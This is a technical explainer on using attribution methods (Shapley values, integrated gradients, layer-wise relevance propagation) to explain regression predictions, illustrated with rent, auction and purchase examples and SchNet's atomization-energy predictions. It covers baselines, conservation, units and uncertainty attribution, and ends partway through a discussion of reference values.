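# Explaining regression models with relevance methods, with predicted atomization energies as the main case

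## What do attribution methods compute, and what is an atomization energy?

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as the price of a house, the age of a person in a photograph or the energy of a molecule, whereas a classifier assigns its input to a category. Attribution methods, also known as relevance methods, explain a single prediction of either kind of model by giving each input feature a score, its relevance, for its share in the output. If the output has a unit, the scores can have the same unit, so the floor area of a house can be scored in euros and a chemical bond in electronvolts. Molecular energies make a good test case because chemists know a fair amount about where the energy of a molecule comes from and can compare the scores with that knowledge.

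Most of the methods were developed for image classifiers. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) asked how much each pixel of a picture contributes to an answer such as "cat" or "no cat". In their setting, an output above zero means that the object is present, so a positive score is evidence for the object and a negative score is evidence against it. A colour scale turns the scores into a heat map over the picture, which is easy to read and did much to make the methods popular. The methods are also used in medical imaging. In *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, red pixels in a tissue image favour a class and blue pixels contradict it, on a scale normalised to run from −1 to 1. Normalisation discards the absolute size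 of the scores, which matters little in a heat map but would make an attribution of an energy much less useful.

### A linear model

Suppose that a model predicts the monthly rent of a flat, in euros, from its floor area in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres:

$$\text{rent} = 10 \times \text{area} - 20 \times \text{distance} + 300$$

A flat of 60 square metres, 5 kilometres out, comes to 600 − 100 + 300 = 800 euros. One could stop there and credit the area with 600 euros and the distance with −100, but then 300 euros belong to neither feature. A comparison removes the difficulty. Write the model as $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, with a weight $w_i$ for each feature and a constant $b$, the bias. Choose a second input $\tilde{x}$, the baseline input, and subtract its prediction. The constant cancels:

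$$f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) = \sum_i w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

The right-hand side is already a sum with one term per feature, and each term can serve as the score of its feature:

$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

Let the baseline input be a typical flat of 50 square metres, 8 kilometres out, for which the model predicts 640 euros. The area then gets 10 × (60 − 50) = 100 euros and the distance gets −20 × (5 − 8) = 60 euros. Together they make up the 160 euros by which the flat exceeds the typical one. (The 640 euros are the reference value of this comparison, an output that many different baseline inputs share.)

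*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) derives the same formula for a root point, which is a baseline input with a prediction of exactly zero. The scores then add up to the prediction itself. The rent model has more than one root point, and the split of its 800-euro prediction depends on which one is used. With a flat of 0 square metres, 15 kilometres out, the area gets 600 euros and the distance 200. With a flat of 10 square metres, 20 kilometres out, the area gets 500 euros and the distance 300.

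Sensitivity analysis uses only the weights, so it gives 10 euros per square metre and −20 euros per kilometre for every flat in the city. These values correctly describe how the rent would change with one more square metre or kilometre, but they do not add up to a rent, and their signs can differ from those of the relevance scores. For example, distance has a negative weight, but its relevance is positive here because this flat is closer to the centre than the typical one.

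### Nonlinear models

A neural network has no single weight per feature, because the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others. Researchers have extended the linear formula to such models in several ways.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the joint winnings of a group of players. For a model, the features take the place of the players. Take the features in some subset $S$ from the explained input and all the others from the baseline input, and write $x_S$ for the mixture. The score of feature $i$ is the change in the output when $i$ joins $S$, averaged over all subsets that do not yet contain it:

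$$R_i = \sum_{S:\, i \notin S} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[f(x_{S \cup \{i\}}) - f(x_S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of features and $|S|$ is the size of the subset. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ if we add the features one by one in random order. With two features, the formula gives half the effect of adding $i$ first plus half the effect of adding it second.

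Once we define what it means for a feature to be absent, the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total among the features that meets four conditions: the scores add up to the total; features with interchangeable effects get equal scores; a feature that never changes the output gets zero; and the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works for a random forest (a collection of decision trees) as well as for a neural network. However, the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, and 20 features already require about a million evaluations of the model. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit at 15 or 20 inputs, above which users have to sample the subsets at random.

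Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, which replaces the subsets with a continuous path. The gradient of a model is the list of its slopes, one for each feature, and in a linear model the slopes are just the weights. In a nonlinear model the slope at the explained input can mislead. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a score built on that slope would give $x$ no credit for an output of 1. Integrated gradients instead collects the slopes along the whole straight line from the baseline input to the explained input:

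$$R_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. For a linear model, the slope is constant, so the formula reduces to $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$.

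A computer replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues say this usually takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations. Each evaluation gives the slopes for all features at once, so having more features doesn't require many more evaluations. The method needs a model with slopes almost everywhere, a baseline input, and intermediate points at which the model's output is meaningful. A black image is a common baseline for photographs. Molecules are harder because, as Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks*, the method would need a path from some reference molecule to the one being explained, and that path may be unknown or one of several.

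The attributions from both methods depend on the baseline input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the model $f = x_1 x_2$ and the explained input $(1, 1)$. With the baseline input $(0, 0)$, each feature gets 1/2. With $(1, 0)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline.

The methods can also disagree when they use the same baseline input. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, the input $(1, 3)$ and the baseline input $(0, 0)$, integrated gradients gives the entire output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these results "somewhat subjective", but they claim that integrated gradients is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties.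 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and gives four other sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. A user who rejects an axiom in one of these sets can still prefer another method.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method of Bach and colleagues, needs neither a baseline input nor a path. It uses the layers of the network. In a typical network, each neuron $k$ adds up contributions $z_{jk}$ from the neurons $j$ in the layer below (the activation of $j$ times the weight of the connection), adds a bias of its own and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. LRP goes through the same layers in reverse. The whole output $f(x)$ becomes the relevance of the output neuron, and each neuron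 then hands its relevance down in proportion to the contributions it received:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, the inputs receive 6 and 2. If they had contributed 3 and −1, they would receive 12 and −4, which still add up to 8. An input's score can thus exceed the relevance being divided, and scores grow without limit as the sum of the contributions in the denominator approaches zero. Bach and colleagues therefore also give a version with a small stabilising constant in the denominator.

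LRP takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, however many inputs there are. But the user needs access to the weights and activations and must choose a propagation rule, because the general formula does not specify $z_{jk}$. A common variant, LRP-γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Letzgus and colleagues report that explanations are typically noisy without this extra weight, and that increasing it, especially in the lower layers, brings them closer to Shapley values.

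Two networks can compute exactly the same function through different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP, because it depends on the layers, may then explain the same prediction in two different ways. Esders and colleagues see the use of the network's internal structure as an advantage, because they don't have to find a meaningful path between molecules. How much the objection matters depends on whether one wants to explain the function or the particular network that computes it.

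### Conservation and biases

Conservation means that the scores add up to the quantity explained. For the Shapley value and integrated gradients, this quantity is $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, which equals $f(x)$ if the baseline input is a root point. For LRP, it is $f(x)$. A user who only wants the top label from a classifier doesn't need conservation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that it matters when the output is used as a number, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Letzgus and colleagues consider it crucial for regression, since the energy assigned to part of a molecule has a physical meaning only if the energies of all the parts add up to the total.

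The biases inside a neural network can break conservation in LRP. Each neuron's sum $z_k$ contains its bias $b_k$, which comes from no input. If the denominator of the LRP rule includes the bias, then, as Bach and colleagues show, the layer below receives

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k \left(1 - \frac{b_k}{z_k}\right)$$

where $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ is the relevance that neuron $k$ hands to neuron $j$. Let the inputs contribute 3 and 1 and let the bias be 1, so that the sum is 5, and let the neuron's relevance also be 5. The inputs receive 3 and 1, and the bias absorbs the remaining 1. With a bias of −1 the sum is 3. A relevance of 3 then turns into 3 and 1 on the way down, one more than there was to distribute. The stabilising constant absorbs some relevance as well.

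Leaving the bias out of the denominator restores conservation. In the first case the inputs would receive 3.75 and 1.25, a total of 5. But this total includes a share of the output that came from the bias, so assigning it all to the inputs is somewhat arbitrary. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value avoid this problem because they use only the network's output and its slopes.

Bad explanations can also satisfy conservation, since one can multiply any set of scores by a constant until they have the right sum. Bach and colleagues themselves give a counterexample, in which each feature of a linear model receives a share of the output in proportion to the absolute size of its term. For the flat above, with terms of 600 and −100, this rule would credit the area with about 686 euros and the distance with about 114. The scores sum to 800, as they should, but the distance gets a positive score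 even though its term lowers the rent.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that it agrees with what experts believe about the subject. The two are easy to confuse. In the heat maps that Bach and colleagues made for a classifier of aeroplanes, the blue sky appeared to count in favour of an aeroplane, while the tails of the planes consistently received negative scores. This is implausible, but it may well be faithful if the classifier had learned that photographs of planes tend to have sky in them. In that case, the heat map is evidence of a weakness in the classifier. A map that outlined the plane would have been more plausible, but it could have been unfaithful to the model.

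Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method. The same problem arises when a molecule's relevance scores contradict chemistry, because the network may have learned something false or the method may have misrepresented a sound network.

### Atomization energy

The atomization energy of a molecule is the energy needed to separate it completely into its isolated atoms:

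$$E_{\text{at}} = \sum_i E(\text{atom}_i) - E(\text{molecule})$$

A stable molecule has less energy than its separated atoms, so its atomization energy is positive. Some papers use the opposite sign. For example, Letzgus and colleagues define the atomization energy as the molecule's energy relative to the separated atoms, which is negative, and train their network on the "negative atomization energy", which is positive. With the positive convention, a larger value means a more tightly bound molecule. Stretching a bond beyond its natural length makes the molecule less stable and lowers the atomization energy.

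For water, the atomization energy is the energy needed to remove one hydrogen atom plus the energy needed to split the remaining OH. In larger molecules, too, most of the energy goes into breaking bonds, and bonds differ in strength. Bond order is roughly the number of electron pairs that two atoms share, so a single bond has order one, a double bond two, and a triple bond three. The bonds of an aromatic ring such as benzene lie between single and double. Between the same two elements, a bond of higher order takes more energy to break. This is very well established, so it is a natural first check on an explanation.

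Papers on atomization energies use two units, electronvolts (eV) per molecule and kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol). One eV per molecule is about 23 kcal/mol. Breaking one carbon–hydrogen bond in ethane takes about 101 kcal/mol, or 4.4 eV. The usual target for predicted energies is "chemical accuracy", which means an error of at most 1 kcal/mol, or about 0.043 eV. This is around one per cent of the energy needed to break that carbon–hydrogen bond.

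### From atoms and positions to an energy

The standard training dataset is QM9, which Ramakrishnan, Dral and colleagues (2014) published in *Quantum chemistry structures and properties of 134 kilo molecules*. It covers 133,885 small, stable organic molecules made of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine, each with at most nine heavy (non-hydrogen) atoms. *Chemical property prediction under experimental biases* lists the twelve QM9 properties that machine-learning studies commonly predict. One of them is the internal energy at absolute zero, and subtracting the energies of the free atoms from it gives the atomization energy.

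Two features of the QM9 dataset affect any explanation of a model trained on it. The energies come from quantum-chemical calculations at a level of approximation that *QM-sym, a symmetrized quantum chemistry database of 135 kilo molecules* gives as B3LYP/6-31G(2df,p), so a network trained on them learns that approximation rather than measured values. Each molecule also appears only in its relaxed shape, where the forces on the atoms vanish, so the dataset has no examples of what happens when a bond stretches.

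*SchNet* (Schütt, Kindermans and colleagues, 2017) introduced the network that many of the explanation studies use. The network takes a list of atoms, with their elements and positions, and computes an energy from it.

1. Every atom starts with a list of 64 numbers that depends only on its element. All oxygen atoms start out identical, and training determines the numbers.
2. An interaction block updates each atom's list with information from the other atoms. For every pair of atoms, a small neural network converts the distance between them into a set of weights, a filter, and multiplies the other atom's numbers by it. The atom adds up the results, and after some further processing the block adds them to its previous list. In the notation of *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* (2018), with $r_{ij}$ for the distance between atoms $i$ and $j$,

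$$x_i^{(t+1)} = x_i^{(t)} + \sum_{j \neq i} v^{(t)}\bigl(x_j^{(t)}, r_{ij}\bigr)$$

3. Two more interaction blocks, with weights of their own, repeat the update.
4. A final set of layers, the same for all atoms, converts each atom's list into a single number, and the sum of these numbers is the predicted energy.

The model uses only the distances between atoms, so rotating or shifting the molecule doesn't change the prediction. The filters vary smoothly with distance, so the energy does too, and its derivatives with respect to the atoms' positions give the forces on them. A model that can provide forces this way is a machine-learned potential.

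Networks that repeat updates of this kind are called message-passing networks. SchNet's designers did not use the term, but *Machine-Learned Potentials for Solvation Modeling* (2025) classes it as one because its blocks serve the same function. In the versions that Esders and colleagues examine, atoms exchange information directly only within a cutoff distance. More distant atoms can affect each other only through intermediate atoms, over several blocks.

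Schütt and colleagues report that SchNet has an average error on QM9 of 0.31 kcal/mol when trained on 110,000 molecules and 0.59 kcal/mol when trained on 50,000, both well within chemical accuracy. The version that Letzgus and colleagues trained for their explanations has an average error of 0.017 eV, or about 0.4 kcal/mol.

SchNet's last step adds up one energy term per atom, but these terms don't separate each atom's contribution from that of its surroundings. By then, each atom's list has been updated three times with information from nearby atoms, so the term for a carbon atom also reflects its neighbours and their neighbours. GNN-LRP, a form of LRP for such networks, recovers their part by following the energy back through the interaction blocks, from atom to atom. SchNet also receives no list of bonds or bond orders, so if its explanations give more energy to a double bond than to a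 single one, the network must have learned the difference from elements and distances alone.

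## What goes wrong when a method made for classifiers explains a number?

The formulas for the Shapley value, integrated gradients and LRP work for any numerical output, so one can apply them unchanged to a regression model. Letzgus and colleagues report that most applications to regression either did this or turned the problem into a classification, sometimes with useful results. They discourage using the methods unchanged because a classifier's output has convenient properties that a price or an energy lacks.

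### Zero as the unstated reference

For a cat classifier, an output of zero is typically the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Explaining the score relative to zero therefore makes sense, because it shows why the output is "cat" rather than "no cat".

A regression model has no such boundary, so its user has to choose a reference value $\tilde{y}$ to compare the prediction with. Letzgus and colleagues treat this value as part of the question. The question "Why is this item worth 1,200 dollars?" is too vague, but adding "when it usually costs 1,000" gives it a definite answer.

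If the user doesn't choose a baseline, many methods compare the prediction with zero. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe a network that predicts the Earth's average temperature from a map of temperatures. With a baseline of zero, its attributions explain why the network predicted 15.4 °C rather than 0 °C. The scores spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics, which Higgs and colleagues consider physically defensible, but they don't explain why one year is warmer than another. The baseline also depends on the temperature scale. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is about −18 °C, so switching the output to Fahrenheit would compare the same predicted temperature with a colder baseline.

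Atomization energy has a better zero, the molecule pulled apart into atoms. But a meaningful reference value can still be too far from the prediction to be useful. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, trained a network to predict ratings of Spanish red wines and explained its predictions for the excellent ones. In a standard attribution, price was by far the most important feature. When they compared the excellent wines with good ones instead, price contributed almost nothing. In the network's predictions, a high price separates decent wines from poor ones but does little to separate excellent wines from good ones.

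### An auction with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the effect of the reference value with an auction in which the item sells for the highest bid. If bidder A offers 1,100 and bidder B offers 900, the price is 1,100. To compute Shapley values, we need the price for every subset of bidders, where an absent bidder counts as a bid of zero. We use the last column later.

| Bidders present | Price | Excess over 1,000, or zero |
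|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1,100 | 100 |
| B only | 900 | 0 |
| A and B | 1,100 | 100 |

With a reference value of 0, averaging over the two orders in which the bidders can join gives

$$R_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(1100 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1100 - 900) = 650$$

$$R_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(900 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1100 - 1100) = 450$$

These scores reasonably explain why the price is above zero, since either bidder alone would have raised it most of the way. But suppose the seller will not sell for less than a base price of 1,000 and wants to know where the extra 100 came from.

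Subtracting 1,000 from every price doesn't help. The Shapley value uses only differences between outputs, so the constant cancels and the scores remain 650 and 450. Letzgus and colleagues therefore clip the shifted function $f$ at zero:

$$g^+(x) = \max(0,\, f(x) - \tilde{y})$$

This gives the last column of the table, and the scores become

$$R_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 0) = 100$$

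$$R_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(0 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(100 - 100) = 0$$

Bidder B adds nothing to the seller's gain because B would not have bought the item at the base price, but with a reference value of zero, B gets about 41 per cent of the credit. The difference matters if the seller uses the scores to decide where to advertise the next auction.

Clipping treats all outputs below the reference value as equal. With bids of 900 and 800 and a base price of 1,000, every entry in the last column would be zero, and the scores would not show why the sale failed. Letzgus and colleagues use this form of clipping only when the reference value lies between zero and the prediction, and they acknowledge that it can introduce some bias even then.

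The effect of the reference value also depends on the method. Integrated gradients, starting from two bids of zero, gives A the whole 1,100 and B nothing, because A's bid is higher all along the straight line to the actual bids. With this method, moving the reference value to 1,000 changes the amount of credit but not who gets it.

### Units and the size of a score

A classifier's score is usually an abstract quantity, such as the log-odds that a picture shows a cat. Few users would know how to interpret 0.7 units of it, so they look at the heat map or the ranking of the features. Letzgus and colleagues note that tests of explanation methods also often measure only this ranking.

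In regression, the size of each score is useful in itself. A seller can compare a score of 100 euros with the cost of an advertisement, and a chemist can compare a score of 4 eV with the measured strength of a bond. Such comparisons require conservation. A list of the most important features has no unit, and the slopes from a sensitivity analysis have a different unit for each feature.

Some LRP rules pass relevance down only through positive contributions. This suits a search for evidence in favour of a class, but it can hide opposing effects in a regression. Suppose a neuron with a relevance of 500 received contributions of 600 and −100. The ordinary rule passes down 600 and −100, while the positive-only rule passes down 500 and 0. Both pairs sum to 500, so a conservation check would not reveal that the negative effect has disappeared. Higgs and colleagues warn that this can distort explanations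 of weather and climate, where many outcomes are a balance of opposing processes. Letzgus and colleagues themselves used a positive-only rule in the convolutional (image-processing) layers of a network that predicts age from photographs.

Higgs and colleagues also tested how reliably attributions with correct signs have correct sizes. They trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that produce chaotic motion, and calculated two sets of reference attributions directly from the equations. One set matched methods with a built-in comparison, such as LRP, and the other matched methods with a user-chosen baseline, such as integrated gradients. When methods were compared with their matching reference, the signs agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of cases and the sizes had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.99, excluding the positive-only rule. When they were compared with the other reference,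 the signs still agreed in 65 to 76 per cent of cases, but the correlation of the sizes fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. Someone who checked only the signs could easily have missed that the two kinds of method measure different things.

### Why rescaling does not repair the scores

Multiplying scores by a constant can correct their sum but leave the individual scores badly wrong, as in the rent model. Its slopes of 10 and −20 sum to −10 (if we ignore that their units differ), so we would have to multiply them by −16 to reach the 160 euros by which the flat's rent exceeds the typical flat's. Area would then get −160 euros and distance 320, but their true contributions are 100 and 60.

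Rescaling makes more sense when the original scores already have the right unit, but it still fails in the auction. To explain the 100 above the base price, we could multiply 650 and 450 by 100/1,100, which gives about 59 and 41. We could also subtract half of the base price from each score, which gives 150 and −50. Both pairs sum to 100, but neither matches the 100 and 0 of the clipped calculation. Multiplying by a positive constant preserves the proportions between the scores, so it can't show that a feature stops mattering or changes sign when the reference value changes.

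Such sign changes occur in trained networks. Letzgus, Müller and Montavon explained a network's age predictions for people whose predicted age was over 77. The standard explanation gave the mouth area a positive score, but the score became negative when measured relative to an age of 77. To check the negative score, they replaced the mouth with that of an average, younger face, and the predicted age rose for many of the photographs.

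Letzgus and colleagues tested both corrections on five small datasets, using clipped Shapley values as the standard. They scaled the error so that random scores with the correct sum have an error of 1. Multiplying LRP scores by a constant gave errors between 0.21 and 0.83. Subtracting an equal share from each feature was often far worse than random, with an error of 47 in one case. Their own two methods, which retrain or restructure the network, did moderately better than multiplication, with average errors 17 and 22 per cent lower. All these errors are measured against a standard that depends on clipping.

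### Sorting the outputs into classes

A common way around these problems is to turn the regression into a classification. For example, one can train a classifier to predict whether a price exceeds 1,000 and then explain the classifier. This is simple, and existing tools work unmodified. The threshold also provides a natural reference value, and sometimes the class is all the user cares about. A seller may only want to know whether an item will sell, and Higgs and colleagues give storm severity as an example of a naturally categorical forecast.

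Letzgus and colleagues object that many functions have the same decision boundary. They name three that exceed 1,000 exactly when the price $P$ does: $P$ itself, $\tanh(P - 1000) + 1000$, which levels off almost immediately on either side of the boundary, and $P^2/1000$. To see what this does to an explanation, take bids of 1,300 and 1,100 and calculate Shapley values for the excess over 1,000, with clipping as before:

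| Function explained | Output | Score of the 1,300 bid | Score of the 1,100 bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 1,300 | 250 | 50 |
| $\tanh(P - 1000) + 1000$ | 1,001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $P^2/1000$ | 1,690 | 585 | 105 |

The three functions are identical as classifiers, but only the first gives scores in units of money. The second gives both bidders equal credit because either bid alone would have crossed the threshold. A trained classifier resembles the second function in this respect. It estimates the probability that the price exceeds 1,000, which is close to one whether the price is 1,300 or 2,000.

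Letzgus and colleagues trained one network to predict age and another to decide whether a person is over 50. For a photograph of a 50-year-old, the explanation of the first network relative to an age of 40 had no strong scores on the face. They took this to mean that the person had no features untypical of that age group. They say that explanations of the classifier could not convey such fine detail. However, they showed only three photographs, and a classifier with several age groups would have been a fairer comparison than one with a single boundary.

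The method of Letzgus, Müller and Montavon keeps the ranges but not the loss of units. It divides the output $y$, assumed to be positive, into slices of width $\tau$:

$$z_m = \min(\max(y - m\tau,\, 0),\, \tau), \qquad m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

The slices add up to $y$ and have its unit, and one can explain each of them separately. For the original auction and slices of 500, the Shapley values are:

| Part of the price | Bidder A | Bidder B | Total |
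|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 500 | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| 500 to 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| 1,000 to 1,500 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Whole price | 650 | 450 | 1,100 |

Both earlier answers are in the table. B's 450 comes entirely from the part of the price below 1,000, where B's bid would have done almost as well as A's.

Letzgus, Müller and Montavon tested the slices on wind turbine data, to which they had added known losses from a rotor not facing the wind. Standard LRP overestimated these losses, while the slice-by-slice explanations were much closer to the true values on average. On five other datasets, the slices improved a measure of faithfulness by 2.5 to 51 per cent for LRP and by 2 to 11 per cent for integrated gradients. With LRP, though, the user has to train an additional part of the network to separate the slices, and if this part is badly trained, it may not reproduce the original model's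 reasoning.

### Explaining uncertainty

A classifier's score also gives a rough idea of its confidence. A probability of 0.99 for "cat" suggests less doubt than 0.55, although neither number necessarily matches how often the classifier is right. A predicted price of 1,100 euros doesn't show whether the error is likely to be 5 euros or 500. Models that predict numerical properties of molecules have the same limitation. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) lists several ways to estimate the uncertainty separately, such as measuring how much several models disagree or how far a molecule is from the training data.

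Letzgus and colleagues left open how to combine a prediction and its uncertainty in one explanation. Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, took up part of the problem by attributing the uncertainty itself to the inputs. They use an ensemble of $M$ networks and measure uncertainty as the variance of the predictions $y_m$ around their average $\bar{y}$:

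$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M} \sum_m (y_m - \bar{y})^2$$

Each network's prediction gets an ordinary attribution, with a score $R_{im}$ for feature $i$ in network $m$. If the scores add up to the prediction, the deviation $y_m - \bar{y}$ is the sum of the deviations of the scores from their own averages. Squaring that sum and averaging over the networks gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s^2 = \sum_i \sum_j \text{Cov}_m(R_{im}, R_{jm})$$

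The covariance of a feature with itself is the variance of its score. For two different features, the covariance is positive if their scores tend to be high in the same networks and negative if one tends to be high where the other is low.

Suppose two networks predict how much a flat's rent exceeds a typical rent. For the first, the explanation attributes 100 euros to area and 60 to distance, a total of 160. For the second, it attributes 140 and 40, a total of 180. The variance of the predictions is 100. The variance of the attributions is 400 for area and 100 for distance, and their covariance of −200 counts twice, so the sum is 400 + 100 − 400 = 100. The attributions to each feature differ considerably between the networks, but the differences partly cancel in the predictions.

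These numbers are in squared euros, which brings back the problem of units. Their square roots are in euros, but the 20 for area and 10 for distance don't add up to the total uncertainty of 10. A user who wants one score per feature must also decide what to do with the joint terms. Dropping them leaves 400 and 100, whose sum is five times the correct total. Dividing them equally between the two features gives 200 and −100, which add up to the correct total.

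Bley and colleagues compared both versions on seven regression datasets by removing features in order from highest score to lowest and recording how fast the variance fell. The version without joint terms did best, averaging 0.269 (lower is better), followed by the version with the correct sum at 0.284, LRP applied directly to the variance at 0.288, and sensitivity analysis at 0.482. This test depends only on the order of the features, so it supports using the method to find sources of uncertainty but doesn't show that the sizes of the scores are meaningful.

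The joint terms were useful in an application to German electricity prices. During a storm in February 2020, the ensemble was especially uncertain around midnight, and the explanation linked this to the combination of high renewable production and low demand. Bley and colleagues found that, over the whole month, uncertainty tended to be high when demand exceeded renewable production only slightly or not at all. They suggest that conventional power stations, which are costly to turn down, may sell below cost at such times and make prices more volatile.

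The covariance formula works only with attribution methods whose scores satisfy conservation and depend linearly on the prediction, as *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper accepts LRP and integrated gradients but not Shapley values estimated by random sampling, which can vary from run to run even for a single network.

The variance of a score is also commonly used to measure how far to trust the score. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) explains this with a linear model whose weights are uncertain. The score $w_i(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$ is then uncertain too, and its uncertainty grows with the feature's distance from its baseline. If the rent per square metre is 10 ± 1 euros, a flat 10 square metres larger than the typical one gets a score of 100 ± 10 euros for its area. This range shows how uncertain the explanation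 is, whereas Bley and colleagues set out to explain why the prediction is uncertain.

Other researchers have explained measures of uncertainty besides the variance. *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) applies Shapley values and related schemes to prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the true value with a stated probability. An interval's width has the same unit as the output, so the scores can be in euros again. Its feature rankings differed markedly from those based on measures such as the variance. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) attributes entropy, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, and extends the approach to several outputs that depend on each other.

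Researchers have not agreed on how to choose among these explanations. Schiller and colleagues evaluated versions of the covariance method with eight metrics, on wine ratings and handwritten digits. Methods based on gradients were more consistent than those that alter the inputs, and they responded more reliably when the researchers increased the uncertainty. But agreement between the methods was low, and Schiller and colleagues conclude that no single metric is enough to judge the methods.

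## What should a prediction be compared with?

Explaining a difference involves choosing a reference value $\tilde{y}$, which is an output, and a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, which is a complete set of features. These choices are easy to confuse. The baseline input determines the reference value, but different inputs can produce the same reference value.

Suppose a purchase costs $f(x) = x_1 x_2$ euros, where $x_1$ is the quantity in kilograms and $x_2$ is the price per kilogram. Three kilograms at 2 euros per kilogram cost 6 euros. With a reference value of 0, the baseline input can be any purchase that costs nothing, such as $(0, 0)$, no goods at a price of zero, or $(2, 0)$, two kilograms for free.

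The slope of $f$ with respect to quantity is the price, and its slope with respect to price is the quantity. On the straight line from $(0, 0)$ to $(3, 2)$, the price averages 1 and the quantity averages 1.5, so integrated gradients gives

$$R_1 = (3 - 0) \times 1 = 3, \qquad R_2 = (2 - 0) \times 1.5 = 3$$

On the line from $(2, 0)$, the price still averages 1, but the quantity averages 2.5:

$$R_1 = (3 - 2) \times 1 = 1, \qquad R_2 = (2 - 0) \times 2.5 = 5$$

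Both pairs add up to 6 euros, so we can't use conservation to choose between them. Switching to the Shapley value wouldn't help, because it gives the same scores for these two baselines. A shopper with a voucher for two free kilograms might reasonably compare the purchase with $(2, 0)$, while one who could have stayed at home might prefer $(0, 0)$.

### Moving the reference value

Now suppose the shopper wants to know why the purchase costs 6 euros and not 2. Letzgus and colleagues write the function to explain as $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde{y}$, here $x_1 x_2 - 2$. The old root point $(0, 0)$ is no longer a root point, because $g$ is −2 there. Instead, every purchase that costs 2 euros is one, such as 1 kilogram at 2 euros, 2 kilograms at 1 euro, or 3 kilograms at 67 cents. Letzgus and colleagues describe three remedies. Applied to the purchase with integrated gradients, they divide the extra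 4 euros as follows:

| Remedy | Baseline input | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one root point | (1, 2) | 4 | 0 |
| Choose one root point | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Choose one root point | (3, 0.67) | 0 | 4 |
| Average over root points | The three above | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| Clip at zero | (0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Clip at zero | (2, 0) | 0.83 | 3.17 |

Using a single root point requires computing only one explanation, and it is the obvious choice if the user has a particular alternative in mind. Otherwise, the choice may bias the explanation, as Letzgus and colleagues warn. The first three rows show that this bias can be as large as the whole difference.

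One could pick the root point closest to the explained input, but closeness depends on the units. If we measure the quantity in grams and the price in euros, the closest root point is almost exactly 3,000 grams at 0.67 euros, and we attribute nearly all of the 4 euros to the price. If we measure the quantity in kilograms and the price in cents, the closest root point is almost exactly 1 kilogram at 200 cents, and we attribute nearly all of the 4 euros to the quantity. Dividing each feature by its typical spread removes the units, but the result then depends on the dataset used to calculate the spread.

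Averaging the explanations over many root points reduces this bias but does not fully remove it, because someone still has to choose the root points and their weights. Averaging also multiplies the computation. If one explanation takes 50 gradient evaluations, averaging over 100 root points takes 5,000.

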